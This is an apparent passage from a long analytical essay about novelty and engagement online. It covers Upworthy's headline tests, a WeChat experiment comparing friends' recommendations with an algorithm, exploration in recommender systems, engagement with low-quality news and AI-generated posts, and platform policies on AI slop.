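Tests at a second publisher give some support for simple wording. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) scored headlines on common words, readability and informality. Simpler headlines got more clicks in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post* and 22,664 at Upworthy. The relationships were very weak. Differences in simplicity between headlines in the same test had a correlation with differences in clicks of 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Even at the *Post*, simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. The Upworthy figure is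 also less reliable because the analysis used so many tests that it must have included some from the period when random assignment failed.

Shulman and colleagues then asked 524 people to choose from a list of ten headlines. About 35% picked a target headline when it was simply worded and 22% when it was complex, and people later recognised phrases from simple headlines more accurately. Journalists who took the same test did not favour the simple headlines, so they may misjudge what their readers will choose. *Easy to Understand, Easy to See* (2026) also links the choice of headline to how easy it is to read. A preference for easy reading can work against a preference for novelty, since unfamiliar subjects often need unfamiliar words.

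### The curiosity gap

Upworthy was best known for headlines that describe a story without revealing its main point. Journalists call this a "curiosity gap", a term that goes back to the economist George Loewenstein's 1994 theory that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they would like to know. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that have caught a person's attention.

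Readers need a specific question to be curious about, so a headline can leave out too much. Suppose engineers find a cracked beam under a bridge and the council closes it. "Something happened in town on Monday" gives readers too little to wonder about. "Council closes Mill Bridge after engineers find cracked beam" gives them nearly the whole story, so many will see no reason to click. "What engineers found under Mill Bridge made the council close it" gives them just enough to want the missing fact. In experiments with trivia questions, people were most curious when they were about 50% confident that they knew the answer, which resembles the infants' preference for moderately surprising events.

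Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, looked for the same pattern in Upworthy's headlines. Nine earlier published results on whether curiosity headlines work were mixed, with two positive, three negative and four showing no clear effect. *The curiosity effect*, for example, found that summary headlines did better than curiosity headlines, both in the laboratory and on nine local newspaper sites. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the effect of a curiosity headline depended on how much the competing headlines revealed.

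They measured this with a concreteness score, based on how easily people can picture each word. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and the names of people, places and organisations always score 5. A headline's score is the average over its main words. When 176 people rated headlines directly, their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the computed scores. The researchers then analysed 8,977 sets of headlines that had appeared with the same image, and estimated how concreteness affected clicks:

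effect of a more concrete headline = 0.168 − 0.058 × (average concreteness of the headlines in the test)

The effect is the change in the log odds of a click when a headline is two standard deviations more concrete. It is positive in sets of vague headlines, falls to zero where a set's average concreteness is about 2.9, and is negative above that. In the vaguest sets, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In the most concrete sets, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one.

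Adding concrete detail significantly increased clicks in only 8.7% of the tests and significantly reduced them in 50.9%. Upworthy would therefore probably have gained clicks on about half of its stories by making the headlines even vaguer. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's visitors may have been unusually fond of vague headlines, since they had already come to a site full of them.

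Each visitor saw a randomly chosen headline, but the overall concreteness of each set of headlines was not random, because the editors wrote each set for a different story. The evidence that the effect changes direction comes from comparing tests of different stories, so it is weaker than evidence from a comparison within one test. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of how much a headline reveals. "A tomato and a hammer changed her life" names things readers can picture but does not tell them what happened.

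A click also shows only that the headline made people want to find out more. The fact it withheld may be one they already knew. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a 2026 article about teaching people to recognise clickbait, quotes the headline "Why You've Never Heard of This Top Travel Destination". The headline implies that the destination is new to every reader, including those who have been there. The article separates deceptive clickbait, where the story does not match the headline, from clickbait that withholds a fact but then delivers it. Upworthy's tests counted clicks on both kinds in the same way and did not measure whether readers finished the story or felt misled.

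### Writing for Facebook's ranking

Upworthy tested headlines on its own site, but its stories spread on Facebook. One of its founders' early successes came from changing a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...". The video received 17 million views. By the end of 2013, according to reports that Matias and colleagues cite, Upworthy was the fastest-growing media company in the world. Facebook users were sharing its articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. In 2014, Upworthy reached about 50 million people a month.

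A better headline could also move a story up a feed ranked by engagement. The routine report in the earlier example scored 0.09, with 0.04 of that from clicks. If its publisher found a headline that got 1.83 times as many clicks, as the better of the two cartoon headlines did, and shares stayed the same, the score would rise to about 0.12. That is a 37% increase without any change to the article. Gains this large would be rare, and some would be due to chance, but a publisher that tests every story collects many small gains.

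Other publishers copied the style, and in March 2015 Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer posts written in the styles associated with Upworthy. Upworthy's monthly audience had peaked during the years the archive covers, and in 2017 it merged with Good Worldwide.

Facebook's change can't explain all of the decline, because Upworthy's headlines were already becoming less effective before 2016. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines from late in the archive got far fewer clicks than early ones, and suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. If so, the novelty that mattered at Upworthy was in how the headlines were written, and it wore off as readers saw more of them. The tests can't confirm this, because all the headlines in a test ran at the same time. Comparing early and late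 headlines therefore means comparing different stories shown to different visitors. The site's layout also changed over the period.

Publishers kept withholding information in headlines after Upworthy's heyday. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point* describes a study by Jieun Shin and colleagues of 568 Facebook headlines from 95 US news outlets, many about controversial subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers found both "information bait", which leaves out a key detail so that people will click, and "rage bait", which uses mockery and insults to provoke a reaction. If a platform restricts one style of headline, publishers can try another. Rage bait can succeed without clicks on a feed that also counts comments and reactions, which Facebook began to weight more heavily in 2018.

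## When people prefer the familiar: a WeChat experiment with 2.1 million users

Upworthy's staff knew which headline each visitor saw but not what that visitor had read before, so we can't tell from their tests whether people prefer subjects that are new to them. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, keeps its users' reading history. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, used that history in a randomised experiment and found that people were much less likely to click on an article if they hadn't recently read about its topic.

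### Friends against an algorithm

The experiment ran from 14 to 27 January 2022 in Top Stories, a WeChat channel that recommends articles. Friends share some of the articles by tapping a "wow" button, and the most recent of these appear at the top. An algorithm picks the others based on each user's past behaviour.

Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 2,141,267 users to three groups of about 714,000. The algorithm group saw only articles chosen by the algorithm. The named-friends group saw articles that friends had shared, with the friends' names underneath, and the hidden-friends group saw friends' articles without the names. Comparing the two friends groups isolates the effect of the names, and comparing the algorithm group with the hidden-friends group isolates the effect of how WeChat chose the articles.

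When users ran out of articles shared by friends, WeChat filled their feeds with articles chosen by the algorithm. Judging by the sample sizes in the regressions, friends had shared only about one in nine of the articles seen by the two groups meant to get friends' articles. The experiment therefore understates the difference between friends and the algorithm, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Measuring what is new to each reader

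WeChat gives each article one main tag from a list of 60, such as education or religion. Huang and colleagues noted the tags of the articles each user had clicked on in the month before the experiment, an average of 12.5 articles per user. They counted an article as new to a user if none of those articles had the same tag.

This yes-or-no measure treats a topic the user clicked on once like one they clicked on twenty times. The researchers therefore added a second measure, marginal diversity, which uses Shannon entropy to express how evenly a person's reading is spread across topics:

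H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the user's clicks that went to topic i. Marginal diversity is the entropy of the user's history with the new article added, minus the entropy without it.

Suppose a user has clicked on eight sport articles and two about politics, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Another sport article would lower the entropy by 0.04 bits, a politics article would raise it by 0.12, and a cookery article would raise it by 0.37. Only the cookery article is on a new topic, but marginal diversity also distinguishes the politics article, which would broaden this person's reading, from the sport article, which would narrow it.

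The score depends heavily on how much someone has read. The same cookery article would add only 0.07 bits for a user with 80 sport clicks and 20 politics clicks. Any article would be on a new topic for a user with no clicks, but it would add no diversity, because a history of one article has an entropy of zero.

### Half the odds of a click

Across the three groups, the odds of a click on an article about a new topic were 0.518 times those for an article about a familiar topic, after controlling for the article's position and popularity and the user's age, sex, city and number of contacts. For example, if a familiar article has a 5% chance of a click, its odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 0.518 gives odds of 0.0273, or a 2.65% chance, for a comparable article on a new topic.

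The odds ratio for marginal diversity was 0.249 for a whole unit of entropy, but one article hardly ever adds that much. For an article that adds 0.1, the odds of a click fall by 13%, so a 5% chance becomes 4.4%.

The actual click rates follow from the regressions without controls:

| Who saw which articles | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm group, all articles | 16.8% | 10.4% |
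| Hidden-friends group, all articles | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Hidden-friends group, friends' articles only | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Named-friends group, friends' articles only | 12.7% | 5.7% |

Users preferred familiar topics in every row, and the preference was strongest for articles that friends had shared. Seeing friends' names weakened the preference slightly, but had no detectable effect on it among users under 30.

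### Less novelty on screen, more in the clicks

The friends groups saw about 1.3% more articles on new topics than the algorithm group did. But among the articles people clicked on, the share on new topics was 2.8% higher in the algorithm group than in the hidden-friends group.

Both can be true because clicks depend on what people see and on how they respond to it. Suppose the hidden-friends group sees 1,000 articles, half of them on new topics. At the click rates in the table, its members click on about 46 of the new-topic articles and 79 of the others, so 36.5% of their clicks go to new topics. The algorithm group sees slightly fewer new-topic articles, 494, but clicks on 51 of them and 85 of the others, so 37.5% of its clicks go to new topics. That share is 2.8% higher than the hidden-friends group's, as in the experiment.

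The algorithm got more clicks on both kinds of article, but its advantage was 14% on new topics and only 6% on familiar ones. One likely reason is that a friend shares the same article with everyone, while the algorithm can search all the available articles for the one about astronomy, for example, that would suit a particular football fan. Another is that the algorithm uses a long record of each user's behaviour, while the researchers' measure covers only one month. If someone reads about gardening every spring, the measure counts a gardening article in January as new, though the algorithm may well have a record of that interest. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

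Huang and colleagues go a little far in concluding that the results challenge the idea of the "filter bubble", in which algorithms trap people among things they already like. The algorithm showed people a narrower range of topics, and the diversity of what they clicked on rose by a tiny amount, 0.005 units of entropy per article. Topic tags also don't show whether all the politics articles in a feed take the same side.

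### Do people really prefer the familiar?

The comparisons between groups are reliable, because WeChat assigned users at random and the groups matched on every characteristic the researchers checked. The odds ratio of 0.518 is less reliable, because nobody randomised which articles were new to which users, so it compares different articles and different people.

A larger worry is that light readers make new topics look unpopular. Someone who clicked on one article last month has 59 new topics, while someone who clicked on a hundred may have only a few. People who seldom clicked last month will probably seldom click this month, whatever the topic. Huang and colleagues do not list users' earlier click totals among their controls, so part of the gap between new and familiar topics may only reflect the gap between light and heavy readers.

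The history also records only clicks, so it omits articles that people saw and ignored. A user may have scrolled past thirty articles about the army without opening one, and the next would still count as new. A low click rate on it would show a settled lack of interest in the army rather than a dislike of the unfamiliar. And because a user with 12 past clicks can have at most 12 familiar topics, at least 48 of the 60 count as new, including some the user enjoyed six weeks earlier.

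The researchers got similar results with a graded measure of novelty, 1/(n+1), where n is the number of articles the user had clicked on under the same tag. The measure falls from 1 for an unread topic to 0.5 after one click and 0.2 after four.

Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Tencent, which owns WeChat, and a confidentiality agreement restricts access to the data. Tencent was using the experiment to explore a move away from friends' recommendations, so a result that favours the algorithm suits it. It is less clear why the company would want to find that users prefer familiar topics.

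A much smaller study of a mobile news app found a similar pattern. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) used six months of logs to compare the articles the app recommended with the ones users opened. For each user, Park calculated the chance that two articles picked at random would belong to the same category. Among the 251 users with enough data, it was about 8 percentage points higher for the articles they opened than for an equal number of recommended ones. These users also narrowed their own reading, although many of their clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines and notifications.

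So the direction of the WeChat result is believable, but the halving of the odds probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity itself.

### Fresh news about familiar things

Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the evidence that novelty attracts people comes from treating different kinds of novelty as one. A report on last night's match is recent, and the score may be a surprise, but the topic is very familiar to a football fan, so it would count as old on WeChat's measure. Digg's users could likewise favor the newest stories while still choosing their usual subjects.

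The Twitter study of true and false rumours is harder to reconcile with the WeChat results, because it also measured novelty by topic, and the widely retweeted false rumours scored higher. But its novelty test left out rumours that people ignored. The WeChat data include the articles people passed over, so they are better evidence of whether novel topics attract clicks. They are weaker evidence about sharing, since people may share things for their friends' benefit.

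Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, propose a way to combine the two tendencies. They build on Loewenstein's theory of curiosity, including his point that people can notice a gap in their knowledge only in a subject they partly know. Most measures of novelty give the same score to two videos equally far from a viewer's usual taste, even if the viewer has watched several things similar to the first and nothing similar to the second. On Li and Tuzhilin's account, only the first can make the viewer curious, and the ideal recommendation is something new on a subject the viewer partly knows. They score curiosity so that it rises with the size of the gap and then falls, like the infants' attention to boxes of toys, and the peak depends on how much the viewer knows about the subject.

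Older evidence from Twitter suggests that familiarity also helps messages spread. Harrigan, Achananuparp and Lim (2012), in *Influentials, novelty, and social contagion*, followed a community of users for five months and related retweets to who followed whom. Popular users were "inefficient hubs" because they received more messages than they could attend to. Messages spread better in close-knit groups, even though people there might be expected to tire of hearing the same things from each other. Harrigan and colleagues suggest that members of such groups find messages more relevant because they share interests, and that passing messages on strengthens their bonds. They claim in their subtitle that "old news" has viral power, but their evidence for this is indirect because it comes from the structure of the network.

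### Clicks today and visits next month

A platform that wanted only the next click could respond to the WeChat result by keeping to familiar topics, but that might not keep people coming back. *AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content*, a 2023 seminar abstract, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Articles recommended by the algorithm got more clicks and longer reading times, but those recommended by friends got more shares and did more to keep people using the platform. Friends' names contributed to the difference in retention, so it may have had more to do with social connection than with the articles themselves.

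Over longer periods, a system that shows people only what they already click on also learns nothing about how they respond to everything else. Engineers deal with this through exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to see how people react. These may be topics that are new to a user, or items that are new to the platform and have had few viewers.

Ordinary experiments tend to undervalue exploration. Users who get more uncertain recommendations click less at first, so the harm shows up quickly. But once exploration has revealed a good new video, it also appears in the comparison group's feeds, so both groups benefit. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would explore only their own 5% of the videos, and the comparison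 group would have a separate 5%.

Reserving some slots for new and little-seen videos led to 54% more videos getting over 10 million positive interactions within three months. The researchers didn't count interactions from the period when a video was getting special treatment. In a separate test, Su and colleagues removed a random part of the video stock for each user for four weeks. Fewer people had a satisfying visit on a given day, and the loss grew over time. The researchers judged satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers.

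Finally, they changed the ranking itself. The usual system scores each video by its best estimate of how likely the user is to finish it. The new one drew each score at random from the plausible range around that estimate. Videos with few viewers have a wide range, so they sometimes ranked first. Over six weeks the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and users responded well to 1.25% more topics. The researchers suggest two causes, that people discovered new interests and that they like recent short videos, but only the first concerns novelty to the user.

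Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has tested recent content for longer. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running experiment in which some users see only Pins from before it began. Other users also see new Pins, but lose an equal number of Pins at random so that both groups have the same number available. Exploring new Pins had short-term drawbacks, but gains in retention outweighed them. In 2025 new Pins raised the number of successful shopping visits by 18.5%, over five times the gain for other visits in North America. Here too, "fresh" means new to Pinterest, so a fresh Pin may still closely resemble others the user has seen that week.

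### Offering people unfamiliar topics

Experiments on topics that are new to the user have found smaller gains. In 2025 engineers at Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, used a language model to guess up to 16 new interests for each user from a month of searches. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that the share of novel items users saw rose by almost 5%, but the company's usage metric rose by only 0.15%. The rest of the system also made more novel recommendations, as it picked up interests that the new items had revealed. *When Relevance Meets Novelty* (2025) reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, recommended unfamiliar categories for 20 days and gained 1.2% in sales.

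Even small gains are encouraging for unfamiliar topics, since people generally click on them much less often. These gains probably depend on choosing the topics carefully. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), Google's engineers recommended groups of topics that users had never interacted with. When they used people's past reactions to select among these groups, users watched and apparently enjoyed more of the videos, but the recommendations became slightly less novel. The engineers note that high novelty and high satisfaction rarely occur together.

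### Boredom

People can also tire of what they like, which researchers call satiation. Users' preference for familiar topics over two weeks doesn't rule this out, because the WeChat experiment did not examine how their responses changed as they saw more articles on one topic.

Li and Tuzhilin's measure of curiosity includes the size of the gap, the viewer's knowledge of the subject, and a reference point. The reference point is the average unfamiliarity of the person's past choices, with more weight on recent ones. Two viewers with the same tastes may therefore want different amounts of novelty from the next clip if one has just watched ten similar clips and the other has just watched ten very different ones.

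They tested this with records from Yelp, a review site. Their full system ranked an item the user later chose in its top ten 51.2% of the time. Giving past and recent choices equal weight reduced this to 48.9%, and using the same reference point for everyone reduced it to 48.1%. Recent experience seems to matter, though only moderately. The test measured how well the system predicts choices, whereas a direct test of boredom would vary how often people see the same topic.

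The researchers then added curiosity to the ranking of a large Asian video platform for a month in 2021, in an experiment with 516,201 users. Users became 2.75 percentage points more likely to click on a recommended video and 1.97 points more likely to finish it. The researchers also report an extra 0.71 minutes of viewing per recommendation, which is hard to explain by the extra clicks alone. At about three minutes a video, those clicks would add less than a tenth of a minute, so most of the gain must come from people who would have clicked anyway watching for longer, or from what users watched next.

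The effect varied greatly with age and was largest among users under 30. Among those over 60, it was nearly 14 points lower than among users who had not given their age. Li and Tuzhilin warn that curiosity can backfire with people who prefer familiar content. The effect was also larger for people with longer viewing histories, as one would expect if curiosity requires some knowledge. A platform that gave everyone the same amount of novelty would therefore probably serve its older and newer users badly.

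For some purposes, people want the same thing again. In an experiment between April and June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, Pinterest's engineers favoured Pins that users were likely to save and revisit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with a larger rise over a week than within a day.

### The bedtime reminder that kept people up

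Surprising evidence on exploration comes from a Chinese short-video app's attempt to get people to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign in 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these videos higher for a random group of users until each user had received one.

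The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign week and its total use by about 2%. Eight weeks later its late-night use was still 3.6% higher than that of other users. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign worked as "forced exploration". In their account, the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that these users liked them, and the users' reactions to the reminder corrected this. After the campaign the group's feeds contained more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about news and books. Luo and colleagues rejected the novelty of the reminders as an explanation because it should have raised interest mainly in the reminders themselves and then worn off.

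The persistence fits this explanation, but the size of the effect is puzzling. Only 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users. If the reminders caused the whole increase, each person who saw one because of the campaign used the app almost twice as much at night that week, after a single video of under 30 seconds. The share of celebrity videos in the feed was also only 1.5% larger, compared with 3.9% for games. The system may have learned something more general about these users, such as a taste for light entertainment at night, but the researchers could observe only its recommendations, not what it had learned.

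## Engagement with low-quality news and AI-generated posts

Huang and colleagues knew whether an article's topic was new to a WeChat reader, but not whether the article was any good. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied news links in more than 10 million posts on seven social networks and found that people engaged slightly more with links to less reliable sources. They mention novelty as a possible reason but did not measure it. More recently, AI tools have made striking images and videos very cheap to produce, and researchers have begun to measure how such posts do in feeds.

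### Ten million links on seven networks

Mosleh and colleagues collected posts that linked to news sites on X, LinkedIn, Bluesky, Mastodon, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. The last three carry mostly right-leaning news. Most of the posts date from January 2024, but the periods for GETTR and LinkedIn were longer. The researchers took quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a published list of 11,520 web domains that combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Rounded to the nearest quarter, Infowars scores 0, Breitbart 0.25, Fox News 0.5, *The New York Times* 0.75 and the BBC 1. They measured engagement by counting likes and reshares.

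Simply comparing posts with high and low scores would be misleading, because the people who post them have very different audiences. Suppose one account has a huge following and mostly links to reliable sites, while another has few followers and mostly links to unreliable ones:

| | Links to reliable sites | Links to unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Large account | 90 posts, 200 engagements each | 10 posts, 214 each |
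| Small account | 10 posts, 3 engagements each | 90 posts, 3.2 each |
| Average per post | 180 | 24 |

Each account gets 7% more engagement when it links to an unreliable site. Across all posts, though, links to reliable sites seem to get more than seven times as much engagement, because the accounts that share them have larger audiences. Mosleh and colleagues removed the effects of follower numbers, posting habits and skill at catchy wording by comparing each user's posts only with that user's other posts.

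On all seven networks, a user's links to lower-quality sites got more engagement than the same user's links to higher-quality ones. Links to the lowest-scored sites got about 7% more than links to the highest-scored ones, or one extra like or reshare for a post that would otherwise get 14. High-quality news was still far more common and got far more engagement in total.

The consistency is surprising because the networks differed a lot in other ways. News quality was lower on average on networks where the news was more conservative. Conservative news also got more engagement on networks where most news was conservative, and liberal news got more where most news was liberal. But the pattern for quality was the same on left-leaning and right-leaning networks. The result is also broader than the Twitter finding about false rumours, which covered only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine.

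### Preference or ranking?

Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users' preferences, rather than algorithms, may explain the gap. Their main evidence is Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. The gap was particularly large there, so it can occur without engagement-based ranking. They found a similar pattern on the messaging app Telegram, which was not one of the seven networks. But Mastodon is the only one of the seven they identify as chronological, and its users may differ from those of the other networks.

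X was the only network that reported how many people saw each post. Links to lower-quality sites also got more views there, but the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. Extra views therefore can't fully explain the extra engagement, and people who saw these posts were probably more likely to engage with them. The extra engagement also doesn't appear to have brought a matching increase in views. X's algorithm may have held some of these posts back, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers.

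These findings do not rule out an effect of ranking. To measure one, researchers would have to show the same posts to similar people in ranked and unranked feeds. An apparent preference for low-quality news may also reflect differences in subject, timing or tone, which comparing posts by the same user does not remove. Someone might link to Reuters for a routine report on interest rates and to a partisan site for a story about a scandal, adding an angrier comment to the second. The audience may respond to the scandal or the anger without caring about the source.

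The researchers give novelty, negative content and moralising content as examples of what users might prefer, but they did not test any of them. A domain score rates a publisher, so it can't show whether a particular story was false or whether readers had already heard it.

The gap came more from weak engagement with a few large, reputable outlets than from strong engagement with unreliable ones. Links to Reuters and four big American newspapers, including *The New York Times*, did comparatively badly, and the overall gap remained after the researchers allowed for paywalls. Novelty might explain the weak engagement, since stories from such outlets spread widely and followers may already have seen the news before a friend links to it. But the articles may also be drier, or people may see less point in resharing something everyone can find. Mosleh and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations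 because they had no record of what each follower had already read, which WeChat does have.

### AI images among the most viral fakes

Mosleh and colleagues studied links to publishers, but much of what people see in feeds has no publisher behind it, including the realistic pictures and short videos that anyone can now generate by typing a description. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines how AI-generated images and videos perform on X. Its dataset contains 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries from 2021 to January 2026, drawn from misleading posts in Community Notes, the programme in which volunteers write corrections.

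The entries fall into three kinds. Miscaptioned items are real pictures with false descriptions, such as an old photograph of a flood presented as today's. They made up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. AI-generated items made up 16% of the images and 13% of the videos, and nearly all the rest were edited real pictures.

The researchers called a post viral if its likes, retweets and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. They then calculated a "virality share" for each kind:

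virality share = (share of viral posts that are of this kind) / (share of all posts in the sample that are of this kind)

On average, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as elsewhere, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as common. The ratios were 1.02 for edited images and 1.13 for edited videos, and 0.91 and 0.97 for miscaptioned ones. If 16% of the images in a typical month were AI-generated, a ratio of 1.56 would mean that about 25% of the viral ones were.

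These figures are based on a small number of viral posts. The image sample averages roughly 2,000 entries a month, so the top 1% is about 20 posts, and a share of 1.56 means about five AI images where three would be expected. The monthly values therefore vary a lot, although AI items were over-represented in most months.

How posts were selected matters more, because the sample includes only posts that drew a note. It leaves out harmless AI pictures, fakes that nobody noticed, and posts that X or users deleted. A picture with a false caption is often easy to check, while a good AI fake may escape notice until many people have seen it. If so, the AI fakes in the sample would be unusually popular. The timing fits this, since AI images typically waited 11.7 hours for their first note, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. The labels are also partly automatic. Manual checks of samples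 agreed with the AI label for 91% of images and 87% of videos.

An overlapping study controlled for more of the differences between posts. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 7.3% contained AI-generated material. The AI posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average, but they got 17% more reposts, 48% more likes and 40% more views. After controls for the author's audience and for the post's topic, tone and type of media, the advantages were 16%, 19% and 12%. This study also relied on Community Notes, so its sample depends on which posts attract notes.

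Neither paper measured novelty, and Drolsbach and colleagues list it among the causes that future research should examine. Their data suggest that many people engaged with these posts for amusement. A language model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and AI posts were almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI items drew likes more than retweets and replies, while miscaptioned items drew more discussion. This pattern could arise because pictures of impossible things may surprise people without persuading them, but pictures that are merely funny or pretty could also produce it.

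### AI writing on LinkedIn

In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary LinkedIn posts rather than misleading ones. They used detection software to score 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026. Scores ranged from 0 (reads as entirely human) to 1 (reads as entirely AI-generated). Like Mosleh and colleagues, they compared posts by the same author, and found that each 0.1 increase in the score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

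Simple features of the posts accounted for 92% of the association between AI writing and higher engagement, so the association does not show that readers found AI writing novel. AI-assisted posts were longer, which explained 60% of the association, and contained fewer links, which explained another 34%. They also asked more often for comments, shares and follows. Once the researchers controlled for such features, posts with more AI writing did about as well as posts with less. The researchers had considered it plausible that AI writing would reduce engagement, because AI-generated text is less varied than human writing and readers might have found it less novel and ignored it.

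Long posts may get part of their advantage from LinkedIn's ranking, because they take longer to read and the ranking favours posts that people stay on. The data can't show whether people liked long posts more or saw them more often.

The detector also makes mistakes. It put 6.6% of posts written before the release of ChatGPT in its most AI-like class, compared with 23.2% of recent posts. And the study is correlational, so it can't rule out that authors use AI for the posts they care about most. Authors whose scores rose by at least 0.1 during the period got 5.6% more engagement per post in its second half and posted 10.7% more often. But someone trying hard to build an audience might use more AI, post more often and get more engagement.

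### Payment by the view

When platforms pay creators according to their audience, cheap production changes which posts are worth making. Suppose a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views, and one video in 100 gets a million views while the rest get almost none. The average video then earns $10. Someone who spends $200 filming each video loses money, while someone who spends $1 generating each one makes an average of $9 per video, even if the generated videos are no more appealing than the filmed ones. The second person can make 200 videos for the price of one filmed video, and the platform's ranking system picks out the few that people watch.

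Actual payment schemes have features that favour this approach. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) is a study of what Reddit users mean by "AI slop", the common term for low-effort AI-generated material, often produced in bulk. Li and Banks note that TikTok's rewards programme depends mainly on reach and requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days. One example they describe, a melodrama about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one, had 186.5 million views.

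The best-known estimate of what AI-generated YouTube channels earn comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, and is reported in a Hungarian news article, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026). Kapwing examined 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together these had 63 billion views and might have earned $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. Kapwing had to estimate the earnings because only YouTube knows what it paid. The average is also a poor guide to what a typical AI channel earns, because the sample included only the most popular channels.

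### What the platforms have done

Platforms have mostly responded by changing who gets paid and how widely posts spread, and few have tried to ban AI material. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its rule against paying for "repetitious" videos covered mass-produced ones, and renamed the category "inauthentic content". It has since renamed it "Generic or Repetitive", according to the online video news site Tubefilter. That name refers to how similar videos are, and people can make generic videos without AI. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, as saying that the same technology "really enables great stuff" as well as "content farming".

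Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and began testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. Some people who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that YouTube stopped paying for such music in December 2026, so in music it now penalises the use of AI itself.

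Facebook's rules focus on copying. In July 2025 Meta announced that accounts which repeatedly repost other people's material would lose pay and reach, complaining that "too often the same meme or video pops up repeatedly" (Tubefilter, 2025). Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) promises more reach and pay for original posts. But Facebook does not specifically class AI-generated material as spam, and it counts a post as original if its creator "filmed or produced" it directly (Tubefilter, 2026), so people who generate their own videos may qualify. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes a move away from removing AI-generated misinformation and towards labelling it.

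In July 2026, LinkedIn began testing a button that lets users report posts that seem like AI slop, and removed some of its own AI-writing features (Bell, 2026, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*). Kitson (2026), in *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, reports that people used the button more than a million times in its first weeks, and that posts LinkedIn identified as slop became 40% less visible. The 40% figure excludes any slop that LinkedIn failed to identify, which could be a lot.

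AI-generated images are getting harder to detect. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection programs on images from X, half of them AI-generated. One specialised detector caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. The programs also wrongly flagged 15% to 31% of the real photographs, so a platform that relied on them would penalise many people who had used no AI.

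### Does the novelty wear off?

If AI-generated posts do well because they look unlike anything people have seen, they should do worse as people see more of them. Upworthy's headlines lost much of their appeal while the site still used the same style. Some Reddit users in Li and Banks's study had noticed the repetition in AI-generated posts. One asked why the black cat is always the villain, and another joked that the "AI slop cinematic universe is getting crowded". But the researchers searched for people who used the phrase "AI slop", mostly in forums where complaints were likely, so the sample can't show how viewers in general feel.

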